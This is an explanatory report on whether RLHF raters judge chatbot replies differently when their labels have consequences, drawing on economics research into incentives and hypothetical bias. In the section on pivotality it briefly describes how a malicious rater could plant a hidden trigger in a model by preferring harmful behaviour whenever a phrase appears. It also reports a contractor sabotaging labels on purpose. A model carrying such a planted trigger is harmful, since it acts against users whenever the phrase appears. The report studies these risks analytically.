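# Do People Judge AI Outputs Differently When Their Labels Have Consequences?

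## How a label can have consequences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, usually a chatbot, on people's judgments of its replies. People compare or rate the replies, a second program learns to predict their judgments, and training then adjusts the chatbot to give replies that the program predicts people will judge favorably. Developers rely on RLHF for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as a suitable tone or the right amount of caution.

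*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that we can learn what people want by watching what they choose. But a shopper who chooses one loaf over another pays for it and eats it, while someone who labels one chatbot reply as better than another usually collects a small fee and never meets anyone who will rely on such a reply. Economists and psychologists have long asked whether people respond differently in surveys and experiments when something depends on their answers. The question now matters for AI as well, because companies use such labels to shape the behaviour of widely used products.

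### From a rater's screen to a changed model

A feedback provider is any person or AI model whose judgments of outputs help to train a model. Feedback providers include paid raters, product users who press a thumbs-up button, members of the public whom a company invites to take part, and other AI models that act as judges. A label is one recorded judgment, such as "reply A is better than reply B" or "this reply is unsafe".

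Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finds workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents to describe how a contractor for OpenAI reads a real user's ChatGPT prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several replies.

Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a common medicine for high blood pressure, has a headache and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Reply A explains that the two drugs together can strain the kidneys and advises calling a pharmacist first. Reply B says an occasional tablet is fine for most people and gives the usual dose. A reasonable rater could pick either, because A is safer for people with weak kidneys, while B would give most others what they need sooner.

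Real raters have faced similar questions. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, Google's training documents for Bard, its chatbot at the time, included a task on the helpfulness and accuracy of lisinopril dosage advice. Google told its contractors they did not need to "perform a rigorous fact check" for some tasks.

If the rater picks A, that choice is a pairwise label, the most common kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* also lists scores from 1 to 7, which are easy to add up, although different raters use the scale differently. A choice between two replies avoids that problem but may not show how strongly the rater prefers one. Some developers therefore ask raters how strongly they prefer one reply, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*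 that developers have often reduced these answers to A or B before training.

The label then goes through a short pipeline, which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out in four steps:

1. Raters rank or compare outputs.
2. Where several raters judged the same output, developers combine their labels, for instance by majority.
3. Developers fit a reward model to the labels. This is a predictor that gives any output a score.
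4. They use the reward model to adjust the chatbot, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

The usual reward model for pairwise labels rests on a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B, rA and rB are the scores of the two replies, and exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 70 raters in 100 pick the cautious reply, the best-fitting scores are about 0.85 apart, and if 90 in 100 pick it, they are about 2.2 apart. Only the gap between the scores matters because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities.

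In the last step, the chatbot produces many new replies, which nobody has labelled, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. A preference for caution about ibuprofen can therefore affect an answer about sleeping tablets.

AI judges now supply some of the labels too. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI labels about as useful as human ones for this kind of training, but that leading companies still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage. Lambert also says the exact mix of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown.

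### Four kinds of consequence

A label can affect the rater's pay, the rater's standing, other people, and the rater as a later user of the model. One label can have all of these consequences at once, and they may favour different answers.

A rater paid a flat fee per item earns the same for choosing A or B, but reading both replies to the end takes time. Casper and colleagues warn that payment per example gives raters a reason to cut corners. A bonus for matching the company's own answer would fix some of that, but it would also reward raters for guessing what the company wants. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible when a truthful answer serves the respondent at least as well as any other. The flat fee meets this definition only weakly, since the rater has no reason to lie but also no reason to read the replies. The matching bonus fails it for any rater who disagrees with the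 company about the ibuprofen.

Workers' pay also depends on getting future work, which may matter more than the fee for a single item. The reporter Josh Dzieza, quoted in Longreads, describes workers who make decent money if, among other things, they satisfy each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, covers loss of access to work, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure.

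A rater's standing depends on what other people will think of their work. Accountability means expecting to have to explain or defend a judgment to someone. Coyne describes two common checks on raters: comparing their labels with "gold" labels that the designers wrote, and measuring their agreement with other raters. Designers must also decide whether a rater who gives too many unexpected answers should lose the job. On some OpenAI projects, which can include more than ten thousand contractors, contractors check one another. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that reviewers look for colleagues who use a chatbot to do their work, and are ordered not to tell those colleagues how they were detected.

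Checking a rater's labels and asking the rater to explain them both put the rater's standing at risk, but they affect the rater differently. If a label will just be compared with a gold label, the rater can only try to match it. Writing a critique makes the rater look for reasons that a reader will accept, and the rater may then notice that those reasons favour the other reply.

The label can also help or harm people who ask the chatbot a similar question after the training. There may be a great many of them, all strangers to the rater, who will never learn what happened to them. The label will probably come too late for the person with the headache, who got an answer before any contractor saw the question.

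Some raters will later use the model themselves, so they have a personal stake in it. A rater might want direct answers for herself but cautious ones for everyone else, and then self-interest and concern for others would lead to opposite labels on the same pair. A product user who presses thumbs-down on an evasive reply is already both a rater and a user.

### Only a consequence the rater believes in can affect the judgment

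A label helps to change the model only after the rater has chosen it, sometimes months later, so the change itself cannot affect the rater's choice. Only the rater's expectation of a consequence can, and it may do so even if the consequence is imaginary. A real consequence that the rater doesn't know about has no effect on the judgment.

Raters often have little basis for predicting what effects their labels will have. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (in English, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a worker under the pseudonym Katya who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria for the data company Mercor. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. After two days the project paused, and soon afterwards a supervisor announced that it was over. Katya could be fairly sure that someone would check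 her work, because it went to other workers for review, but she had almost no information about what effects it would have beyond that.

Official statements can mislead raters about whether their labels have consequences. Android Authority reports that when a change in Google's policy for raters drew criticism, a spokesperson replied that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help the company measure how well its systems work. A rater who reads this could reasonably conclude that a choice between A and B changes nothing for patients. Other raters must have made the opposite mistake and agonised over labels that had no effect. Lambert expects developers to throw out a good part of the early batches in a typical data contract, and thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model.

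Several terms depend on what a person believes. A hypothetical judgment is one that a person gives believing that nothing will follow from it, whether or not that belief is true. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice takes effect. Consequentiality is a respondent's belief that the answer has some chance of affecting an outcome the respondent cares about. A rater who knows that the label will change a chatbot but doesn't care about chatbots therefore lacks it. Training awareness, a narrower term, means knowing, while choosing or labelling, that the data will train an AI.

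A developer can use a single sentence to make raters aware that their answers will be used for training. Coyne contrasts only asking raters whether an output is offensive with asking whether the system "should not be able to produce this output", which shows them what their answers are for.

### How little one rater counts

A rater may believe that the labels matter but doubt that her own do. If a thousand raters each contributed 500 labels to a dataset of 500,000, each rater's share would be 0.1%. These figures are hypothetical because developers seldom publish real ones. *Decoding Alignment (2025)*, a survey of how companies describe their training data, found no information on the number of annotators for Meta's Llama 2, although Meta otherwise wrote about the model's data at some length.

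Pivotality is how far one person's answers determine the final outcome, and here it is tiny. Suppose all the labels concerned choices like the one about ibuprofen, and 70% favoured the cautious reply. If one rater switched all her votes for the direct reply to the cautious one, that share would rise to at most 70.1%, and the gap between the two scores would grow from about 0.847 to about 0.852, which is too small a change for any patient to notice.

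The average can mislead, however, because labels are not interchangeable. If only 2,000 of them concern medicines, a nurse who gave 500 of those supplied a quarter of the evidence on the subject. Casper and colleagues describe a more alarming possibility, that a malicious rater could plant a hidden trigger in the model by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. They add that nobody yet knows how feasible such attacks are. A small share can also matter morally when the product reaches hundreds of millions of people. How raters view their own influence is a question for experiments on pivotality, some of which this report discusses later.

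### What could change

Stakes could change how carefully raters judge outputs, how harsh they are on average, how they rank the outputs, and how honest they are.

Care is the easiest to put into numbers. *How Humans Help LLMs (2025)* treats each rater as someone who judges a pair properly with some probability and otherwise picks at random. If 90% of careful raters would choose the cautious reply, and raters are careful 60% of the time, the cautious reply wins 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of the labels. The paper allows that raters may choose how careful to be based on how the company assesses them. In practice, careless raters often read only part of a reply. *Tracing How Annotators Think (2025)* tracked raters' mouse movements over 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three people, and found that they disproportionately skipped the later parts of replies. If the warning about kidneys is in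 the last line of reply A, many raters will compare the two replies without having read it.

Stakes could also make a rater stricter with every output. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rater who had given the cautious reply a 5 and the direct reply a 6 might now give them 4 and 5. This uniform shift lowers both scores equally, so the order stays the same. An uneven shift is larger for some outputs than for others. If the rater pictures a patient with weak kidneys, keeps the cautious reply at 5 and lowers the direct reply to 3, the ranking reverses. An uneven shift too small to reverse the order still changes the gap between the scores, and later training can magnify small gaps, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives (2026)* explains.

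In strategic misreporting, a rater's opinion stays the same, but she gives a label she does not believe, to push the trained model towards what she wants. She may think a direct reply about a medicine is slightly better and still choose the cautious one, because she finds chatbots too casual about medicines in general. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* notes that Bradley-Terry reward models can give raters an incentive to do this when preferences differ between groups or contexts. In a cruder case, a contractor who has worked for various AI companies told Cox of choosing replies at random or picking the worst on purpose to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating as well.

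The company's files show "A" both for a rater who honestly changed her mind about the ibuprofen and for one who voted tactically. The two labels differ in validity, which is whether a label measures what its user takes it to measure. If the company takes "A" to mean that the rater finds the cautious reply better, it is right about the rater who changed her mind but wrong about the one who voted tactically.

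People disagree about how often any of this happens, and there are three main views. The first is that stakes leave most judgments unchanged, so a rater who picks the cautious reply for a flat fee would nearly always pick it with a patient in mind too. The second is that people reveal a judgment only when something depends on it, so labels given for a flat fee would be a poor guide to what raters think. The third is that raters who learn what their labels are for stop reporting which reply is better and instead choose replies to influence how the model behaves.

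## First view: stakes leave most judgments as they are

People who take the first view expect that if the rater could earn a $100 bonus for a good answer to the ibuprofen question, she would read both replies more slowly but nearly always pick the same one. She formed her ideas about how careful medical advice should be long before she saw this pair, and a bonus doesn't change them. Most people who agree to do a task also want to do it properly, so they make a fair effort without a bonus. A bonus can make them try harder, but that improves an answer only if the problem was too little effort.

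### Where more effort helps

In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 studies in which people earned nothing, a little or a lot for performing well. Most often, pay made no difference to average performance. They chose the sample informally, combining studies they already knew with every article that varied incentives in four leading economics journals between 1990 and 1998. They say readers can treat the review as "an informed essay or collection of conjectures".

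They explain the mixed results by comparing thinking to production in a factory, where effort is the labour, know-how is the capital, and the task determines how much each contributes. In one of the studies, Libby and Lipe showed people a list of 28 checks that accountants look for when they audit a firm. Some people earned a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they got right, with a $5 bonus for each of the top five. People on performance pay worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items on average, compared with 9.8 for those on flat pay. The difference was smaller when people only had to recognise the items on a new list (16.3 right compared with 15.8), because persistence helps much less with recognising something than with searching one's memory.

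Extra effort can also fail to improve judgments because a task is too easy or too hard. When Kahneman and colleagues offered more money for simple mental arithmetic, people's pupils widened, a sign of harder work, but they did no better than the 88% they got right for low pay. In a bidding problem that almost nobody can solve, real money didn't improve the typical bid. Effort can sometimes make judgments worse. People who had a simple formula for predicting which students would win honours used it less when they earned money for correct predictions, and they got fewer right.

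For the ibuprofen question, then, a bonus should help a rater who would otherwise skip the warning at the end of reply A, but not one who reads the warning and can't tell whether it is true. Outside a laboratory, though, the second rater could look it up or ask a pharmacist. Camerer and Hogarth point out that short experiments give people no time to acquire know-how, and so may understate what incentives do in ordinary life.

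Pay often made answers less scattered even when it didn't change their average. In one bidding experiment, a twentyfold increase in the cost of a mistake barely moved the average bid but halved the spread. When raters choose between A and B, however, less scatter also changes the average, because random picks pull every majority towards 50%. In the earlier example, they shrank a 90% majority to 74%.

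The review also supports the first view less than its headline finding suggests. Camerer and Hogarth noticed that introducing performance pay was more likely to matter than raising it from a modest amount to a large one. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, went back to the 36 studies in the review that compared hypothetical stakes with real ones. In 26 of them (72%), the stakes changed the typical value of at least one outcome. A study that measures several outcomes can meet that standard easily. Still, a rater on a flat fee has no performance pay, so these 36 studies are a better guide to labelling than those that compared small bonuses with large ones.

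Another problem with the claim that most people want to do the task properly is that it holds best for people who volunteer for experiments, many of whom enjoy puzzles. Camerer and Hogarth warn against extending it to people who didn't volunteer. They expect incentives to help when the job is boring and the workers are unmotivated, which may be true of a rater who has already done hundreds of comparisons that week.

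### A month's income for a right answer

One objection to experiments that find no effect is that a few dollars can't make anyone think hard. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested that objection on 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford bonuses that were very large by local standards. Every student first answered two questions without a bonus. The researchers then announced a bonus for correct answers to two questions of a different type. They randomly assigned each session a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), a normal laboratory amount, or 13,000 shillings (about $130), more than the median student's monthly income.

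All the questions came from well-known tests of faulty reasoning. In one, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, 80% of women with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of women without it. The student has to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Of every 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so the chance is 8 in 103, or roughly 7.8%. Most people give a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is. Each student who worked on this type of problem got one problem in percentages and another in numbers of people, with a diagram.

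The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but the tempting answer is 10. In a card test, students chose which cards to turn over to check two rules, an abstract one about numbers and colours and a familiar one about the legal drinking age.

| Task | Correct with the normal bonus | Change with the very large bonus | Largest rise the data allow |
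|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +9.9 points | 18 points |
| Rare-event problem, percentages | 11% | −2.7 points | 4 points |
| Rare-event problem, numbers of people | 25% | +7.5 points | 18 points |
| Card test, abstract rule | 19% | −4.8 points | 3 points |
| Card test, drinking age | 59% | +2.8 points | 14 points |

The last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Students spent about 40% longer on each question when a month's income depended on it, but only their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test clearly improved. Enke and colleagues also showed students an irrelevant number just before asking them to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Each extra point in that number raised the estimates by about half a point, whichever bonus they were offered.

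Economists had expected larger improvements. On average, the 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students whom the team asked to forecast the results predicted that performance would rise by 25% from no bonus to the normal one, and by another 25% from the normal bonus to the large one. The team thinks most of these problems require the right way of looking at them, which people can't find just by trying harder. The bat-and-ball question is an exception because anyone who stops to check the tempting answer can see that it is wrong.

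This is strong evidence that paying people more doesn't give them insight they lack. A company that wants raters to find a subtle error in a proof will do better to hire people who can follow the proof than to raise the bonus. The evidence is weaker on how a bonus compares with a flat fee. All the students answered the questions without a bonus first, so the order may have distorted that comparison, and only the comparison between the two bonuses was randomized. Across the five tasks in the table, accuracy was 3.4 points lower without a bonus than with the normal one. The study also used problems that are famous for misleading people. Much labelling is easier. For example, a rater who misses the last line of a reply could avoid the mistake by reading to the end.

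### Choices with no right answer

Someone who prefers the cautious ibuprofen reply is weighing a small chance of serious harm against a likely benefit, and neither reply is correct in the way that 5 shillings is the correct price of the ball. Experiments on attitudes to risk and delay are therefore a closer comparison than the ball problem. They also test the part of the first view that concerns settled values, because preferring $100 now to $120 next month is not a skill that people can improve.

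The clearest result comes from choices between less money sooner and more money later. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2022) gave a standard list of these choices to 2,038 people in Spain, Nigeria and the UK. Some received what they chose, some had a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, and some knew that the payments were imaginary. On all four measures of patience, the results rule out a difference of more than 0.18 standard deviations between full payment and either alternative. If the measures follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means that a random person from the more patient group would be more patient than a random person from the other group only about 55% of the time. This is stronger evidence than just failing to find a difference, because the study was large enough to exclude all but small ones.

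Recent studies of risk also support this view. Fitzgerald describes a 2021 study in which Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that people chose the safer lottery about as often whether or not the money was real. Hackethal and colleagues found no significant difference in 2023. Older experiments often did find one. In Camerer and Hogarth's review, higher stakes had no effect on risky choices in three studies, increased risk-taking in two, and reduced it in eight. Some of these older studies compared low pay with high pay, and the recent studies used modest sums, so the two sets of results may be compatible. But they don't show that attitudes to risk stay the same whatever the stakes.

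Generosity changed much more. In a "dictator game", one person decides how to divide a sum with another. Forsythe and colleagues found that people gave away an average of 48% when the money was imaginary, 28% when they had about $5 to divide and 23% when they had about $11. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people use imaginary choices partly to present themselves well, and that real money displaces this motive. Choosing between a sum now and a sum next month reveals little about a person's character, which may be why those answers are so stable. Choosing the cautious medical reply may be more like the dictator game, because it lets a rater appear responsible without giving anything up. Willingness-to-pay studies, in which people say what they would spend on something, raise the same problem and supply much of the evidence for the second view.

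### Equal averages can hide a reversal

Stakes may still matter even where paid and unpaid answers have the same average. Fitzgerald points out that most experimenters now want to know how much something changes people's answers, such as whether a sustainability label makes them pay more for food. Stakes could alter the size of that change without changing the overall average.

The following numbers are invented. Raters score the two ibuprofen replies from 1 to 7, and an equal number of them score each reply.

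| Invented scores | Nothing at stake | Something at stake | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reply | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Direct reply | 5.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Average of both | 5.25 | 5.25 | 0 |
| Cautious minus direct | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

A researcher who compared only the averages would report that stakes have no effect, although they have reversed the ranking. Fitzgerald's algebra shows why. Let C be 1 for the cautious reply and 0 for the direct one, and let H be 1 when the stakes are hypothetical and 0 when they are real. Then

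score = α + β₁C + β₂H + β₃(C × H)

where α is the direct reply's score with real stakes, β₁ is the cautious reply's advantage with real stakes, and β₂ is the effect of hypothetical stakes on the direct reply. The last coefficient, β₃, is the amount by which hypothetical stakes change the cautious reply's advantage. In the table, α = 5, β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 0.5 and β₃ = −1. A comparison of averages measures β₂ + ½β₃, because half of the scores are for the cautious reply, and here that is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. No experiment that varies only the stakes can recover β₃. The experimenter has to vary the reply as well.

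The objection is especially strong for AI training, where only the gaps between scores matter. A company could tolerate a uniform shift in scores, but not the invented change in the table. If raters choose between replies instead of scoring them, each label already records a difference, so an experiment on a single pair would measure what matters. But an average over many pairs could still hide changes. The share of raters who choose the more cautious reply could stay at 70% across a dataset while rising for questions about medicines and falling for questions about cooking.

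The same reasoning applies to differences between groups. Fitzgerald criticises a study that compared doctors with students using imaginary gambles, a choice justified partly by earlier work that had found no average effect of stakes. If real money affects doctors and students differently, the gap between them could grow, shrink or reverse.

How often this happens in practice is much less clear. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and a second factor, and none shows a statistically clear change in the second factor's effect. In a dictator game, imaginary money raised giving by about 9 percentage points. It also seemed to reduce the effect of describing the choice as "giving" instead of "taking" by about 9.5 points, but that estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero. In an experiment with yogurt, imaginary stakes made people 18 points more likely to buy but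 had no clear influence on the effect of a virtual-reality shop. In the Nairobi data, estimates were about 6 points higher when no bonus was on offer, while the effect of the irrelevant number was almost exactly the same. This is the opposite of the pattern in the invented table, because the average changed and the difference between conditions did not.

Fitzgerald answers that such changes are hard to detect. In the 2024 version of the paper, Fitzgerald calculates that adequately measuring a change half the size of a main effect takes eight times as many observations. Fitzgerald also cites Campos-Mercade and colleagues there, who found that donation-based incentives made people less inclined to say they would get vaccinated but more likely to do it, even though stated and actual choices were strongly correlated overall.

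A larger test, *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025), imitated five field studies of nudges, which are small changes meant to influence behaviour, using four styles of imaginary scenario for each. The data, published as *Nudging Hypotheticals* (2025), cover 20 experiments and 16,114 participants. As the article's title indicates, imaginary scenarios predicted the direction of an effect better than its size. That would be enough to choose between two nudges, but a reward model also needs the size of the gap between two replies.

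### What would refute the first view

The first view explains why choices about delay stay stable, and why students failed the same puzzles even with a month's income at stake. It is also consistent with cases where pay helps, as long as pay works by making people more careful.

That last condition makes the view testable. In the earlier example, where careless raters pick at random, extra care can raise the cautious reply's share of the labels from 74% towards 90%, but it can't push the share below one half. An experimenter could therefore give the same pairs of replies to two randomly chosen groups, one paid a flat fee and the other knowing that its labels would take effect, and compare the results pair by pair. The replies should be short, because careless raters who skip the end of a long one aren't picking at random, and reading to the end could change their minds. If majorities reversed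 on many ordinary pairs, the first view would be wrong about labels, whether the raters had changed their opinions or started voting tactically.

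## Second view: people reveal a judgment only when something depends on it

A rater who is paid a flat fee loses nothing by picking the cautious ibuprofen reply, and as far as she knows, her choice has no effect. People who take the second view therefore doubt that her label shows what she thinks. They draw on economists' research on surveys about things that nobody sells, such as clean rivers or the survival of a rare bird. Governments use these surveys to decide what to spend, so economists have argued for decades about when to trust the answers.

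### Why a small chance is enough

Suppose a town holds a vote on planting a row of trees. If the plan passes, every household must pay a cost c of $20. The trees are worth v to one resident, and p is the chance that her vote decides the result. Then

expected gain from voting yes instead of no = p(v − c)

If the trees are worth $35 to her and p is one in a thousand, voting yes gains her 1.5 cents on average. If they are worth $12, voting yes loses her 0.8 cents on average. Either way, she does best by voting honestly, and a smaller p shrinks the gain or loss without changing its sign. But if p is zero, both votes are equally good for her.

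Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, defend this theory, which they had set out four years earlier. The theory doesn't predict how people answer surveys that have no consequences. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, prove that voting honestly is the best choice, however other people vote, if four conditions hold: the voter cares about the outcome, the authority can make people pay, the vote concerns a single project, and extra yes votes sometimes make the project more likely and never make it less likely.

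The theory doesn't imply that people lie when p is zero. In a draft printed in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), Carson, Groves and Machina allow that someone with nothing to gain or lose might still answer truthfully, but add that economic theory gives no reason to expect this or to rule it out. Zawojska and Czajkowski (2015), in *Re-examining empirical evidence on contingent valuation*, call truthful answering in this case a very strong assumption. The claim that people reveal a judgment *only* when something depends on it therefore goes further than the theory. The experiments on patience also count against it, since people gave nearly the same answers when they knew the money was imaginary.

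### When a yes commits nobody to pay

Now suppose a charity asks the same resident whether she would give $20 to a tree fund if it started one. Saying yes makes the fund slightly more likely, and she can still refuse to pay when the collection begins. If she values the trees at $5, she does best to say yes and hope that her neighbours pay, so her answer shows only that she would like some trees.

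When the charity starts collecting, people who value the trees at much more than $20 may also let others pay. Carson and Groves therefore expect pledges to overstate what the trees are worth to people and donations to understate it. If they are right, the difference between the two is a poor measure of how wrong the survey was.

Surveys about new products have a similar problem. Someone who says she would buy a product encourages the company to make it, and she can decide later whether she wants it. If a chatbot company asked users whether they would like an optional cautious mode, anyone who might want it someday would have a reason to say yes. The answers would therefore reveal little about how much caution people prefer.

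### How much people overstate

Many studies have compared what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) includes only those that measured both amounts in money and by the same method. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covers studies of things people buy for themselves, and *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* covers a larger set of valuation surveys. Zawojska and Czajkowski describe a 1996 review that compared surveys with estimates from people's behaviour, such as how far they travel to visit a forest.

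| Review | Evidence | Stated value divided by actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | Median 1.35, mean 2.60 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 comparisons | 1.21 on average |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 87 studies, 462 observations | About 2 |
| The 1996 review | 83 studies, 616 comparisons | Mean 0.89 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how reviewers average the results. In Murphy and colleagues' data, most ratios are modest but one exceeds 25, so the mean is nearly twice the median. An earlier review by List and Gallet found that people overstate values by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003) rechecked that review's data in a working paper with the same title as their article. They found 16 apparent coding errors and two ratios above 25 from a single study, which had used different methods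 for the stated and actual values. Two ratios of that size add almost 1 to an average of 55 observations.

The goods also differ. Murphy and colleagues' model predicts that people who say they would pay $10 overstate by almost nothing, while those who say $32.50 overstate by a factor of two. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found a larger bias for more expensive products. The low figure in the 1996 review may reflect its standard of comparison, because researchers have to estimate the value of a forest visit from travel costs, and those estimates can also be wrong.

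The reviews report different effects of question format, the factor that matters most for pairwise labels. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named an amount. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias with indirect methods, which typically estimate what people would pay from their choices between products. Murphy and colleagues' choice category includes many yes-or-no questions at a fixed price, so the findings may not conflict, but together they give little reason to think that asking for a choice removes the bias.

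Carson and Groves object to most of this evidence because the typical experiment compares real payments with answers to a question that people know is imaginary. They call such tests "completely useless" for judging surveys that officials might act on. Carson, Groves and List (2014) raise the same doubt about the experimental literature in *Consequentiality*. The objection makes the reviews less informative about government surveys. But raters who believe that their labels change nothing are more like people answering an imaginary question than people answering a survey that officials might act on.

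### Votes with a known chance of counting

A better test of the formula is to tell people how likely their vote is to take effect. Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, did this at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. Groups of visitors voted on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from the game at which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games. One group knew its vote was imaginary, and another knew a majority vote would decide the outcome. In three other groups, a majority yes vote took effect only if a ten-sided die landed on certain numbers.

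| Chance that a majority yes would take effect | Voters | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 | 60.3% |
| 20% | 50 | 44.0% |
| 50% | 52 | 48.1% |
| 80% | 46 | 41.3% |
| 100% | 96 | 45.8% |

The formula predicts this pattern. Support was about 15 points lower among people whose vote had any chance of counting, and the size of that chance made no clear difference. However, the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1 to 29 points, and the results can't exclude a 15-point difference in either direction between the 20% and 100% groups. An earlier experiment by Cummings and Taylor found that the size of the chance does matter, but Carson and colleagues suspect that voters in that experiment expected someone else to provide the good if they refused.

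Carson and colleagues also gave two groups a reason to vote yes even if they didn't think the stub was worth $10. In these groups a majority yes vote guaranteed everyone a stub, and the die decided only whether they had to pay the $10. With a 20% chance of paying, the stub cost $2 on average, so someone who valued it at $5 should vote yes. In that group 71.4% voted yes, compared with 58.2% in the group with an 80% chance of paying. Counting every yes vote as a judgment that the stub was worth $10 would greatly overestimate how many people thought so.

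Vossler and colleagues studied how much influence people believed their votes had. In Quebec, 220 people voted on twelve tree-planting projects that would cost each of them between C$10 and C$75. Three groups might have to pay. The researchers told the fourth group only that the results would go to a government agency. For a medium-sized project, the group with the clearest payment rule was willing to pay C$45.05 on average, while the fourth group said it would pay C$59.63, about a third more. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. In the fourth group, 30 of the 55 people answered "moderately" or higher, and the valuations of those 30 did not differ significantly from those of the groups that might have to pay.

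This supports the theory less clearly than the ticket stubs do. According to the formula, even a weak influence is enough, but the overstatement came from people who mostly described their influence as weak rather than absent. Perhaps they meant it was practically zero. The researchers also didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people who trust the government may value trees differently for other reasons. And thirty people are too few to show that a difference has disappeared.

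### How survey designers try to correct answers

Survey designers apply some remedies before asking the question. They remind people of their budget, ask them to swear to answer honestly, or tell them that officials will use the results. They also use a "cheap talk" script to warn people that others say yes more often in surveys than when they have to pay. Designers apply other remedies after the question. For example, they can ask how certain people are of their answer and count an uncertain yes as a no.

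*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, concludes that methods for reducing hypothetical bias generally work, though not in every study, and recommends that researchers always use at least one. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* also finds that cheap talk and corrections for certainty reduce the bias, and that remedies work better for private goods than for public ones. Murphy and colleagues found a clear benefit in one version of their analysis but not in another.

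A lower figure is not always more accurate. Carson and Groves point out that a cheap talk script could make people suspect that the trees will be worse than promised, or that their neighbours won't pay. Either suspicion would lower the amounts people state, and researchers would conclude that the script had worked.

### From trees to chatbot replies

A rater neither pays for the reply she chooses nor receives it. The closest case in Carson, Groves and Machina's draft is a charity that asks the public which of two monuments to build, at no cost to them. People do best to name the monument they prefer, because their answer can only make it more likely. The draft concerns monuments and not chatbots, but the argument extends naturally to labels. Let uA and uB stand for how good the rater thinks it would be if the chatbot answered people in the manner of reply A or reply B. Then

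expected gain from choosing A = p(uA − uB)

A rater who cares about patients and thinks her label might count should choose the reply she finds better, however small p is. If she believes p is zero, or doesn't care how chatbots answer, the formula gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

The reviews' estimates of hypothetical bias, 21% and 35%, can't be applied to raters' labels, because raters have no price to ignore. If a rater's scores were all off by the same amount, the error would cancel out when the rater compared two replies. Vossler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which surveys overstated the total value of a good but measured the value of its separate features about right. In their own study, however, the group that could not be made to pay valued an extra 100 metres of trees at C$6.30, compared with C$3.90 in the group with the clearest payment rule. Both groups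 preferred longer rows, but the first exaggerated the difference. If raters did the same with two replies, a reward model would learn the exaggerated gap.

The wish to look good can also affect people's answers when no price is involved. It may explain the generosity in imaginary dictator games, and Haghani and colleagues list it as a possible cause of hypothetical bias when a question has a moral side.

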